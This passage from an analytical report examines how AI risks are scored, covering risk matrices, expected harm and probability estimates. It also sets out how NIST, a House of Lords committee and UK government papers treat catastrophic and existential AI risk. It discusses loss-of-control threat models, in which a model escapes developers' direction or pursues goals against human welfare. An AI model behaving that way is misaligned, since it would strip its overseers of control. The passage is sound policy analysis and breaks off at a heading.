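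In both countries, the people who want to use a system usually help score it. The World Privacy Forum (2024) notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do tools from Dubai and Ghana. In Australia, iTnews reports in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that New South Wales has replaced what its Office for AI called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a more rigid process. The new process could cut evaluation times from days to under half an hour. Stricter rules should make departments' scores more consistent, but the scores can still be wrong if the questions omit something important.

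### What makes a harm severe

Severity combines several things that an assessor could measure separately:

- **Number of people:** Bad advice to 50,000 claimants is worse than the same advice to five.
- **Intensity:** Losing a home is worse for each person than waiting an extra week for a reply.
- **Duration:** A missed payment may cause hardship for a month, but the debt that follows can last for years.
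- **Reversibility:** The agency can pay money it owes, but it may not be able to get a tenant's old flat back.
- **Vulnerability:** A delay that barely affects someone with savings could leave someone without them unable to buy food.

Canada has separate questions on most of these, but its question on how widely a department will use a system is about the proportion of clients rather than the number. A chatbot serving all 400 clients of a small programme would fall in the top band, while one serving two million of a large programme's ten million clients would fall in the bottom band.

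An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described decisions with little to no impact as reversible and brief, and those with a very high impact as irreversible and perpetual. The current version defines the levels only by impact and score, though duration and reversibility still contribute points.

Australia's description of each severity level combines several components. For access to services, a minor problem is limited, reversible and short-lived, while a severe one is widespread and irreversible and affects most users, especially vulnerable groups. This works when all the components rise together, but less well when a harm is extreme for one person and does not spread. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a man that he has lost his disability benefit, and he kills himself. The harm is too extreme and irreversible to be minor, but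 not widespread enough to be severe. An assessor would probably call it major, although none of the descriptions quite fits.

### Why harms to rights have no common unit

The Australian table uses "severe" for very different consequences. A minister losing trust in the agency is one sign of a severe consequence for public confidence, while severe harm covers widespread, profound suffering. Both go in the same column of the matrix, but few people would consider them equally bad.

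A common unit, such as money, would make these comparisons easier. Money works fairly well for lost benefits or damaged property, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that it suits freedom of expression or democracy much less well. The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money.

Courts sometimes put a price on a violated right. In a case cited by Gasiola and colleagues, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay 400 euros to a person whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. That settles what the Commission owed one person, but it would be odd to conclude that 2,500 such transfers are exactly as bad as a million euros' worth of property damage.

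Measuring harm to rights is also hard for more practical reasons. A loss of privacy may be invisible, because part of the harm is the fear that somebody will misuse the information later. People also value the same loss differently, and the effects can be hard to trace. If the chatbot discourages someone from applying for a benefit, the agency may never learn that an eligible person went without it.

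For these reasons, assessors often use ordinal scales, which rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. An official can judge that losing a home is worse than a week's delay without deciding how many delays would be equally bad. Gasiola and colleagues argue that courts already make such rankings when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. Over many cases, the decisions show roughly how much weight judges give to different interests.

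An ordinal scale ranks harms by severity but doesn't show how much worse one is than another. If "minor" is 2 and "major" is 4, a major harm is not necessarily twice as bad as a minor one and could be a thousand times worse. Some researchers propose geometric scales, in which each step multiplies the severity instead of adding a fixed amount, but someone still has to choose the multiplier.

Canada's points involve a similar choice. The Secretariat gives points to "moderate" and "high" and adds them to points for data handling, which in effect creates a common unit. Answers about data can contribute up to 55 points and answers about impact up to 52. This may be a sensible way to decide which projects need more attention, but the weights reflect a policy judgement about what matters, and no measurement could show that they are correct.

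### Likelihood depends on the event

Defining an event differently can greatly change its likelihood. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40 per cent chance of rain. It could mean that rain fell at some point on 40 per cent of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40 per cent of today. In the second case, it is almost certain to rain at some point today.

The same ambiguity arises with chatbots. Suppose a popular general-purpose chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation in 10 million and has 1 billion conversations a year. Each conversation looks very safe. The expected number of serious harms in a year is nevertheless

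1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

If 50 million people each have 20 conversations a year and the risk is the same in every conversation, the likelihood could be any of these:

| Event | Probability | Label in the Australian pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A given conversation causes serious harm | 1 in 10 million | Rare |
| A given user suffers serious harm this year | About 1 in 500,000 | Rare |
| At least one user suffers serious harm this year | Almost 100% | Almost certain |

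All three figures are correct. A user deciding whether to ask the chatbot a question may care most about the first. A regulator should care more about the yearly total because it is responsible for everyone who uses the chatbot.

The choice matters for smaller systems too. If the benefits chatbot had the same rate of harm but only 2 million conversations a year, the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 18 per cent in one year and 86 per cent in ten. On the Australian pilot's scale, the harm would be "unlikely" over one year and "likely" over ten. The pilot's descriptions refer to the "foreseeable future" without defining its length, so two careful teams could choose different labels for the same chatbot.

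Severity and likelihood have to refer to the same event. An assessor scoring one conversation should pair the tiny probability of serious harm with the harm to the people that conversation affects. For a year of conversations, the assessor should pair the high probability of serious harm with about a hundred serious harms. Using the probability for one conversation and ignoring the other 999,999,999 would make almost any popular chatbot look safe.

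Small harms can also add up. Gasiola and colleagues describe social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. Thousands of these posts could together do real damage, which an assessment of one post at a time would miss.

The same label can also mean different probabilities. In the Australian pilot, "rare" means less than 5 per cent. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix I*, a matrix from a separate review on the same government website, it means less than 1 per cent. A 3 per cent risk is therefore "rare" in the pilot and "unlikely" in the appendix.

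Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever interpretation gives them a lower risk level. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For a chatbot, a regulator could ask for the risk per conversation, per user and per year, along with the expected number of people harmed. A company could still underestimate the basic rate of harm, but it would be harder to hide a large total by reporting only a small fraction.

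### Estimating the likelihood of something that has not happened

So far the rate of harm has been known. Before launch, it usually is not. Suppose testers hold 100,000 conversations with the general-purpose chatbot and find no serious harm. The simplest estimate divides the number of harms by the number of conversations:

0 ÷ 100,000 = 0

Taken literally, this result means the risk is zero. But if the true rate were one in 10 million, a test of this size would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no serious harms. The chatbot could pass the test and still cause about 100 serious harms in its first year.

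A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, which is a judgement about how likely different rates are before the test, and updates it with the results. One simple prior treats every possible rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* conversations without harm, the estimated rate is then

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

If there is no serious harm in a test of 100,000 conversations, the estimated rate is about one in 100,000, or roughly 10,000 serious harms over a billion conversations. The estimate is above zero because harm may still be possible even if none occurred in a limited test.

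That figure is probably much too high, since few people would consider a 90 per cent rate of serious harm as plausible as a tiny one. If the testers instead had good evidence from similar chatbots, they might start with a prior equivalent to having seen one harm in 10 million conversations. Their estimate after the test would then imply about 99 serious harms a year. The test results are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the prior. Bayesian estimates avoid a false zero, but with so little evidence they depend mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand.

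People who prefer frequencies can also avoid reporting zero by giving an upper confidence bound, a cautious figure for how high the rate could plausibly be. With no harms in *n* independent conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For 100,000 conversations, that is 3 in 100,000, or up to 30,000 serious harms in a billion conversations. The testers would need about 30 million conversations without harm to lower the bound to one in 10 million, and they would also have to notice every harm.

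The choice of method affects how much testing a company wants to do. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if no observed harm counts as no risk, a company has a reason to collect less data. With the simple Bayesian formula, a company that tests only 100 conversations and finds no harm gets an estimate of about 1 per cent, and has to test more to lower it. Using the upper bound also gives the company a reason to test more. A company could still choose a prior that lowers its estimate, so a regulator would want to see the reasons for that choice.

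More testing helps when testers can repeat the event, such as a conversation about housing benefit. Gasiola and colleagues give the use of AI to create a bioweapon as an example of an event too rare or too far in the future to measure this way. There is no large set of comparable attempts to count, so estimates of its likelihood rely heavily on expert judgement.

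## Why do risk tables fail for rare and extreme harms?

A risk table can rank harms in the wrong order even when every probability in it is correct. Suppose a company assesses two harms that a general-purpose chatbot could cause over the next five years. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that bad medical advice will kill two people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone will use the chatbot to design a pathogen that kills all 8 billion people alive. Both figures are invented, but assume for now that they are right.

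The company scores each harm from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity:

| Score | Likelihood over five years | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Minor injury |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | Serious injury |
| 3 | 10% to 40% | 1 to 9 deaths |
| 4 | 40% to 80% | 10 to 99 deaths |
| 5 | Above 80% | 100 deaths or more |

It then multiplies the two scores. A result of up to 5 counts as low risk, 6 to 11 as medium, and 12 or more as high. The medical advice scores 4 × 3 = 12, which is high. Human extinction scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is low and the same score as a minor injury that is almost certain to happen.

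### How the table reverses the order

Expected harm gives a very different ranking. It is the probability of each possible harm times its size, added up over all of them:

Expected harm = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

*E* is a possible harm, *P*(*E*) is its probability, *s*(*E*) is its severity, and Σ means adding up the results for every *E*. If the company measures severity in deaths, it gets these figures:

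| Harm | Score in the table | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Pathogen | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 |

The 80,000 is an average, not a forecast. The pathogen would almost certainly kill nobody, with a tiny chance that it would kill everyone.

Much of the error comes from the top severity box, which has no upper limit. An accident that kills 100 people scores 5, and so does extinction. Between the medical advice and the pathogen, deaths rise four-billion-fold, but the severity score rises only from 3 to 5. The probability falls 50,000-fold, and the likelihood score falls from 4 to 1. The table therefore gives more weight to the fall in probability, even though it is much smaller than the rise in deaths.

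Multiplying the scores is also dubious because they are only ranks. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that people would hesitate to multiply "high" by "moderate", but the same calculation seems plausible once the words are given numbers.

Logarithmic scales avoid some of this. If each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, adding the scores is the same as multiplying the real quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* includes a shipping table that works this way. On such a scale, the pathogen would score almost five points more than the medical advice, which correctly reflects an 80,000-fold difference. But the severity scale would need about ten steps to cover one death to 8 billion, and most tables have far fewer.

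Real tables have the same open-ended boxes. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts criteria from Britain's National Health Service that put a single death in the same top severity category as harm to a large number of patients. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has a five-by-five table whose top impact level, "catastrophic", has no stated upper limit. A pandemic that infects up to half the population and a national power cut both get this score. The lowest likelihood band is anything below 0.2 per cent, which includes both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion.

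### Without a ceiling, one guess decides everything

The company could abandon the table and use expected deaths instead. Suppose it has a list of 100 ordinary harms, each with one expected death, plus the pathogen. The pathogen's share of the total depends on its probability:

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths from the pathogen | Share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 99.999% |
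| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 89% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 7% |

If the probability of extinction is set at 1 in 100,000, the other hundred entries hardly matter. A safeguard that cut that probability by 1% would prevent 800 expected deaths, eight times as many as eliminating every ordinary harm on the list. That might be the right priority if the probability were reliable, but it is a guess about something that has never happened. Two careful experts could easily disagree by a factor of 10,000, and the company would spend its safety budget very differently depending on which one it hired.

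If the company counted future lives, as Bostrom does, the pathogen would outweigh the other risks at much lower probabilities, and philosophers disagree about whether such tiny probabilities should count for so much. The ceiling in the company's table hides the danger of extinction, but it also keeps a single guess from outweighing everything else. Neither method gives the company a good way to compare extinction with bad medical advice.

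### Cox's case against risk matrices

Risk tables, or matrices, can also put ordinary hazards in the wrong order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk is far greater than the other, a problem known as range compression.

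A risk table can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the hourly leak's severity is rated negligible, so it comes out as a medium risk, while the weekly leak comes out as high. The hourly leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the weekly one.

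The results can be worse than random guessing if frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. Vatanpour and colleagues explain Cox's argument with a two-by-two matrix. Say frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75:

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 (high) | 0.10 (low) | Medium | 0.065 |
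| B | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | Low | 0.14 |

Hazard A has the higher rating but less than half the risk. With these numbers, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, so using the matrix to decide whether a medium hazard or a low one is worse would always give the wrong answer. Tossing a coin would be right half the time. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because people have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare.

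Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that it avoids the worst reversals. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions, with red for the highest risks and green for the lowest:

- **Weak consistency:** Every risk in a red cell is greater than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** A risk that gradually becomes more likely and more severe passes through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
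- **Consistent colouring:** Equal risks get the same colour, as far as possible. No grid can manage this for every cell, so Cox requires it only for red and green.

A matrix that meets these conditions must have only green cells in its lowest-likelihood row, even for the most severe harms. That row includes probabilities close to zero, so each of its cells contains some risks close to zero. If the cell for the most severe harms were red, some of the risks in it would be smaller than some risks in green cells. The other conditions also rule out an intermediate colour.

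A risk matrix that follows Cox's rules for logical consistency gives its lowest rating to a rare harm of the greatest severity. Australia's matrix for government AI breaks these rules by rating such a harm as medium, though for extinction this is surely the better rating. Cox's proof also assumes that severity has a maximum. Without a maximum, the cell for rare and very severe harms contains both negligible risks and enormous ones, and no single rating would suit them all.

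### What matrices are still good for

Cox recommended that people keep using matrices, but with caution and with an explanation of the judgements behind them. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices as a practical tool, agrees that they can mislead when used by people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. But he argues that they focus decision-makers on the most important risks and promote discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. He also objects that the one severity table in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define consequences.

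Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions could transmit in Canada. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix correctly rated the medium risks above the low ones, though some of the risks it rated low were 1,000 times greater than others. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only when the researchers added hypothetical hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

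This is fairly reassuring about everyday hazards, for which hospitals and blood banks have data, but less so about extinction. The researchers' severity scores ran from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst, a range of only 10,000-fold. In the chatbot example, two entries differ by a factor of four billion.

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends risk matrices as a "coarse sift" early in a project, to find the issues that need closer study. If each band of likelihood and severity covers a tenfold range, the risks in a single cell can differ by a factor of 100. The ministry therefore advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. A review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology also found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

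Krisper proposes replacing matrices altogether. Assessors would instead estimate a range for each quantity, run thousands of simulations and plot the probability of losses above any given size. This works better than a matrix for fuel leaks, because assessors can measure the fuel. For an engineered pathogen, the simulation would start from the same guesses as the matrix, and its precise-looking results might make people overconfident.

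### Judging severity first

Gasiola and colleagues describe a "blind spot" in expected harm itself. A regulator that multiplies probability by severity may classify an extremely severe harm as minimal risk because its estimated probability is very low. For example, a regulator that ignored anything below one expected death would ignore a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction, because with 8 billion people that is only 0.8 expected deaths.

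One alternative is a severity-first approach, in which the regulator judges how bad a harm would be and estimates its probability only if the severity is above a threshold. The regulator can dismiss a clumsy advertisement for garden chairs without estimating how often such advertisements appear, but would still consider a pathogen, however unlikely it seems.

A regulator who assessed probability first would begin by discarding unlikely harms. The regulator would probably discard the pathogen before anyone asked how many people it could kill, but would keep the clumsy advertisement for the next stage.

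Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implicitly puts the severity of harm before its probability. For example, the ban on live biometric identification by police requires no estimate of how likely harm is. Some bans in Article 5, such as the one on manipulation, do mention likelihood, but they see this as a secondary check. They also think that lawmakers chose the high-risk uses in Annex III for their severe effects, and that Article 6(3) lets providers take a system out of the high-risk tier if harm is unlikely. On their reading, a very low probability of harm could also move a system from the prohibited tier to the high-risk one.

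The argument is plausible, but the ban on biometric identification is weaker evidence than it appears. Police intrude on people's privacy every time they scan the faces of everyone in a square, so the probability of harm is close to 100 per cent. A regulator using expected harm might well have banned the practice too. The exemptions in Article 6(3) are also partly about severity, since a tool that only removes duplicate documents can't do much damage even if it often fails.

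Gasiola and colleagues would combine the severity-first approach with a balancing analysis, rather than rank systems by severity alone. The analysis weighs the expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose, then compares how much regulation would reduce the risk with what it would cost companies and regulators. Extreme harms would get attention early, but their probability would still matter later. If the regulator simply multiplied probability by severity at that point, it could again overlook extreme harms that are unlikely.

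### How companies can lower their scores

If regulators let companies choose the scoring method, companies could also use that choice for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. In the chatbot example, the company could put extinction in a lower tier by using the five-by-five table, or by setting the probability to zero because no attack has happened before.

Companies can also manipulate the entries in a table. The UK Ministry of Defence warns about "accident splitting", where an assessor divides one danger into several accidents that each look less risky. The chatbot company could divide its bad medical advice into ten types, such as wrong doses and missed symptoms, each with a 7 per cent chance of killing two people. Each type would score 2 × 3 = 6, a medium risk. The table would then show no high risk, even though the chance that at least one type kills two people would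 still be about 50 per cent.

The ministry notes that experts who know the layout of a matrix may choose lower estimates, consciously or not, because a lower risk attracts less scrutiny from managers. A lower rating can also save work. In the car industry, according to Krisper, moving a borderline hazard from the strictest safety level to the next one down can halve the development effort.

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, suggest a way of defining severity that would help with one form of splitting. The authors, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, compare two weather forecasts under a system that issues a warning when any category reaches 10 per cent:

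| Forecast | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 9% | 9% | No warning |
| B | 11% | 0% | 0% | Warning |

Forecast A is more threatening, with a 27 per cent chance of at least moderate weather, but its probability is spread over three categories. Taggart and Wilke solve this with nested categories: "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". A company assessing a chatbot could similarly estimate the probability of at least one death, at least 1,000 deaths and at least a billion. It then couldn't hide a danger by spreading its probability across levels of severity, though it could still divide that probability among different causes.

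### Where should the severity cut-off be?

A regulator that considers severity before probability still has to choose a cut-off for severity. A cut-off of one death would include nearly every popular chatbot, and the regulator would have to estimate a huge number of probabilities. If the cut-off were a billion deaths, the regulator would ignore a model that could help someone kill a million people.

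It is even harder to decide which harms a system could cause. One can imagine almost any software contributing to a catastrophe. For instance, an email assistant might mistranslate a message between two nuclear powers. If every conceivable harm counts, almost every system is above the cut-off. To exclude the email assistant, somebody has to decide that this scenario is too unlikely, which is already a rough judgement of probability.

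The UK government makes such a judgement when it chooses scenarios for its risk register, planning for the worst plausible version of each risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". An earlier edition, described in *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1*, included only events with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. The pathogen in the chatbot example, at 1 in 100,000, would have been left out, however many people it could kill. This cutoff may be reasonable for officials planning stockpiles and rescue teams, which would be of little use after extinction.

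Weather forecasters who acted on every small probability would have the opposite problem. There is nearly always some slight chance of extreme weather, so the public would be under a permanent warning. For this reason, Taggart and Wilke give the lowest warning level to everything in their lowest-likelihood row. They note that the UK Met Office's matrix has yellow warnings in that row, although in practice its forecasters require some minimum likelihood before issuing one. An AI regulator that imposed heavy duties whenever a catastrophe was possible would have a similar problem.

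Sorting by severity first partly moves the problem to the choice of cut-off and scenarios, but I think it is still an improvement for extreme harms. A mistake about severity often makes no difference, since a pathogen that could kill 2 billion people and one that could kill 8 billion would both be far above any sensible cut-off. A hundredfold mistake about probability, however, changes the expected harm by the same factor. Lawmakers can also set a severity cut-off in public and apply it to every company, which leaves companies less room to choose a convenient number. Nested categories would make the exact cut-off matter less.

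Above the cut-off, the regulator needs to decide what probability is low enough to accept. Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI framework gives a number. They propose that a public authority should set the acceptable probability of failure, and that statistical testing should then show whether a system meets it. Their model is aviation, where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be at most one in a billion per hour of operation.

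This could work for a system that makes the same kind of decision many times, such as the automatic braking system in their example. But their method measures a system's own errors under random variations in its input and does not cover deliberate misuse, so it would not produce a probability for the pathogen. Even if it did, the probability would have to be less than 1 in 8 billion to keep the expected deaths from extinction below one, and no feasible test of a chatbot could confirm that.

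## Where do official documents put existential risk?

Even when officials cannot reliably estimate the probability of extinction, they have to decide whether and where to mention existential risk. They generally leave it out, give it its own category, move it to a separate document or body, or include it in the same framework as other risks. One government can do several of these at once.

Official documents usually have a category that covers someone using a chatbot to design a pathogen. They are less consistent about loss of control, where developers can no longer direct, correct or stop a model. Either scenario could in principle end in extinction, but either could also be far less serious. The pathogen might not spread, and the model might only delete a company's files.

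### Left out: the US profile on generative AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, is a US agency that publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) is a companion to the general framework for AI risks that the agency released in January 2023. The profile lists twelve risks:

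- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or false content that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental damage
- harmful bias, or outputs that are too uniform
- badly arranged relations between people and AI, such as over-reliance
- disinformation and other damage to the integrity of information
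- cyberattacks, both by means of AI and against it
- breaches of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- untraceable or badly vetted components from other suppliers

The pathogen fits under the first entry, but the runaway model has no obvious place. NIST says it focused on risks that already had empirical evidence and did not consider "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced future systems. It left open adding risks later.

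The profile includes slow harms, such as the long-term effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. So a distant risk can still qualify if there is enough evidence for it.

It is less clear how much evidence NIST needs to list a risk. Its entry on weapons is itself partly about the future, and it cites research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. NIST listed the risk even though the evidence at the time was fairly reassuring. Those studies date from 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models.

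Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, had suggested adding six risks to the draft. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) lists them as job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control and election interference. Collective failure means harm from many uses of the same model, for example when many employers adopt the same biased hiring tool.

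None of the six became a separate entry in the final profile, although NIST mentioned some of them elsewhere. For instance, it discussed repeated reliance on one model as a risk to the wider economy and society, and said that deepfakes and disinformation could affect elections.

Murray and colleagues also asked NIST to state the scope of the list, including the level of harm, the time frame and whether indirect effects counted. Without a stated scope, a company can't tell whether NIST considered a missing risk unimportant or outside its remit. The final profile's sentence on speculative risks partly defines the scope, but it sets no minimum level of harm and no number of years.

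The GovAI researchers would have put loss of control on the same list as confabulation, but they also recommended that developers have a separate safety policy for catastrophic risks.

NIST does not appear to have revised the profile. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 Biden executive order that had called for the profile, but NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 version in mid-2026. According to the page, NIST is revising the general framework that the profile accompanies.

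Other NIST work has moved closer to what the profile excluded. A presentation by NIST (2026) describes assessments of models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, which people could use for good or ill. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans a separate document with voluntary principles for managing incidents in which highly capable AI agents act outside their intended task during training and evaluation. NIST's guidance would then cover runaway models, but as incidents for their developers to manage rather than as an extinction risk.

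### A category of its own: the House of Lords report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) discusses existential risk under its own heading. The committee, which belongs to the upper house of the UK Parliament, heard from 41 expert witnesses and looked mainly at the next three years. To describe the impact of other security risks, it borrowed a scale from the UK government's 2023 National Risk Register:

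| Risk level | Deaths | Economic damage | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | 1–17 |
| Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | 18–80 |
| Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | 81–400 |
| Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Over 2,000 |

The committee's threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower than the one on Grey and Segerie's scale, which is about 800 million people affected. A chemical attack that killed 1,500 people in Britain would be catastrophic by the committee's definition but far below Grey and Segerie's threshold.

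The catastrophic level has no upper limit, so extinction would fit the numbers. The committee explicitly kept it out of the table and described existential risk separately, as a global threat to human life. It reached different conclusions about each group of security risks:

| Group | Main examples | Forecast in February 2024 | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security risks | Cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic child abuse images, disinformation | The most immediate risks over three years, with minor to moderate impacts | Expand existing protections quickly |
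| Catastrophic risks | Biological or chemical attack, destructive cyber tools, failure of critical infrastructure | Not likely within three years, but possible | Assess how they could arise and develop warning signs |
| Existential risks | Loss of human control over highly capable AI | Almost certain not to happen within three years, and highly likely not to within ten | Monitor, without neglecting opportunities and more immediate risks |

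The pathogen could belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how many people it killed. The committee mentioned an estimate of more than 7 billion deaths for a biological extinction event, but its main existential scenario was closer to the runaway model. In that scenario, people might gradually hand control to systems they do not understand, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

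The committee asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways and warning indicators for catastrophic risk. For existential risk, it asked only that the government monitor all eventualities. It called the wider concerns exaggerated and hoped they would decline as understanding improved.

Its witnesses were less united. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought such models were one piece of the puzzle but could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. He was not certain that overcoming these shortcomings would take more than 20 years. The committee also cited surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035.

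The committee's forecast has no percentages, which makes it hard to interpret. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a paper from the previous year, includes a scale that gives such phrases a numerical meaning:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
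| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

On this scale, if existential risks are "highly likely" not to materialise within a decade, there is still a 10 to 20 per cent chance that they will. This conflicts with the committee's description of the likelihood as a "remote chance", which means no more than 5 per cent. The committee probably used the words more loosely than the scale defines them. Even a remote chance can be far above the 1 in 20,000 cut-off that an earlier edition of the risk register used. A 1 per cent chance over five years, for example, would be 200 times as high.

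The three-year forecasts run out in early 2027, and the government has published newer editions of the risk register. Russell's point about planning is also out of date. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to bring together organisations that develop and test highly capable agents on long tasks, to discuss what to do when things go wrong. This weakens one of the reassuring pieces of evidence behind the committee's ten-year forecast, but does not refute the forecast.

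### The peers' debate

Peers discussed the report on 21 November 2024, and some objected to its treatment of extinction. According to the official record, Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Strasburger complained that the committee had given existential risk seven of its 259 paragraphs. He argued that humanity should not rely on hope, even if the probability was very low, because it would get no second chance.

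His count is right, though catastrophic risk got only thirteen paragraphs. The number of paragraphs is also a weak guide to how seriously the committee took the danger, since a short section can contain a firm recommendation. This section has none, which supports his complaint better than the count does. He was less fair about the forecast, joking that three years was not very reassuring to anyone who hoped to live longer without mentioning that the committee also made a ten-year forecast.

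Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that AI catastrophes were not imminent but wanted a regulatory response. He told the House that AI could pose an extinction risk and that superintelligent systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wanted better warning signs for catastrophic risks but thought the greatest danger was missing AI's opportunities.

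Lord Vallance, replying for the Labour government that had taken office that July, described the existential threat as hotly debated. He said that two prominent AI scientists disagreed about it, with Yann LeCun considering the fear preposterous and Geoffrey Hinton wanting people to confront the danger. He also said that a central government team monitors and assesses AI risks in general. He told peers that, in the long term, its work had to include assessing whether "autonomous harm" would emerge, over what period and with what impact.

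The government was therefore to assess the risk of a runaway model alongside other AI risks, but Vallance gave no deadline. He also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill to introduce those requirements.

### A separate document: the UK's 2023 papers

The UK government had separated near-term risks from more distant ones before the Lords reported. In October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it published a discussion paper on the most capable AI models, with two annexes. Annex B, the paper with the probability scale, covers generative AI up to 2025. The government said it chose this short period because progress was so fast, and measures of AI performance so unsettled, that the implications for safety and security were hard to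 assess.

Annex B compares three overlapping groups of risk. It rates digital risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, as the most likely to occur and the highest in impact. It forecasts that political and social risks, such as mass deception, will become as significant as digital risks by 2025, and that physical risks will probably rise as companies and governments build generative AI into infrastructure. The paper excludes military uses, as the EU AI Act does.

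The pathogen appears in Annex B under "weapon instruction". The government thought generative AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks, though the groups would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. It noted that these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed this up.

The paper does not list a model escaping human control among the most significant risks. Its closest reference is a warning that unanticipated risks would almost certainly arise, some of them because AI systems are unpredictable. Annex B does not discuss human extinction.

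Annex A, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science, considers existential risk directly. It uses scenarios set in 2030 to explore how AI and its risks might develop. It finds too little evidence to rule out that a future system could pose an existential threat if people misused it or failed to control it.

The difference in method makes some sense. Analysts can rank fraud against cyberattacks over 18 months because they already have cases of both, but they have nothing comparable for a system that does not exist, so describing scenarios is more honest than assigning a rank. However, readers cannot use the two annexes to compare fraud with extinction, because they cover different periods and address different questions. EU lawmakers made a similar separation within one law by writing special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

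Annex B's forecasts run only to 2025, which has now passed. The government updated the web page in April 2025 but did not extend the analysis. Some of its judgements were bound to go out of date quickly, such as the one that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025.

### In the same framework: the international report and China

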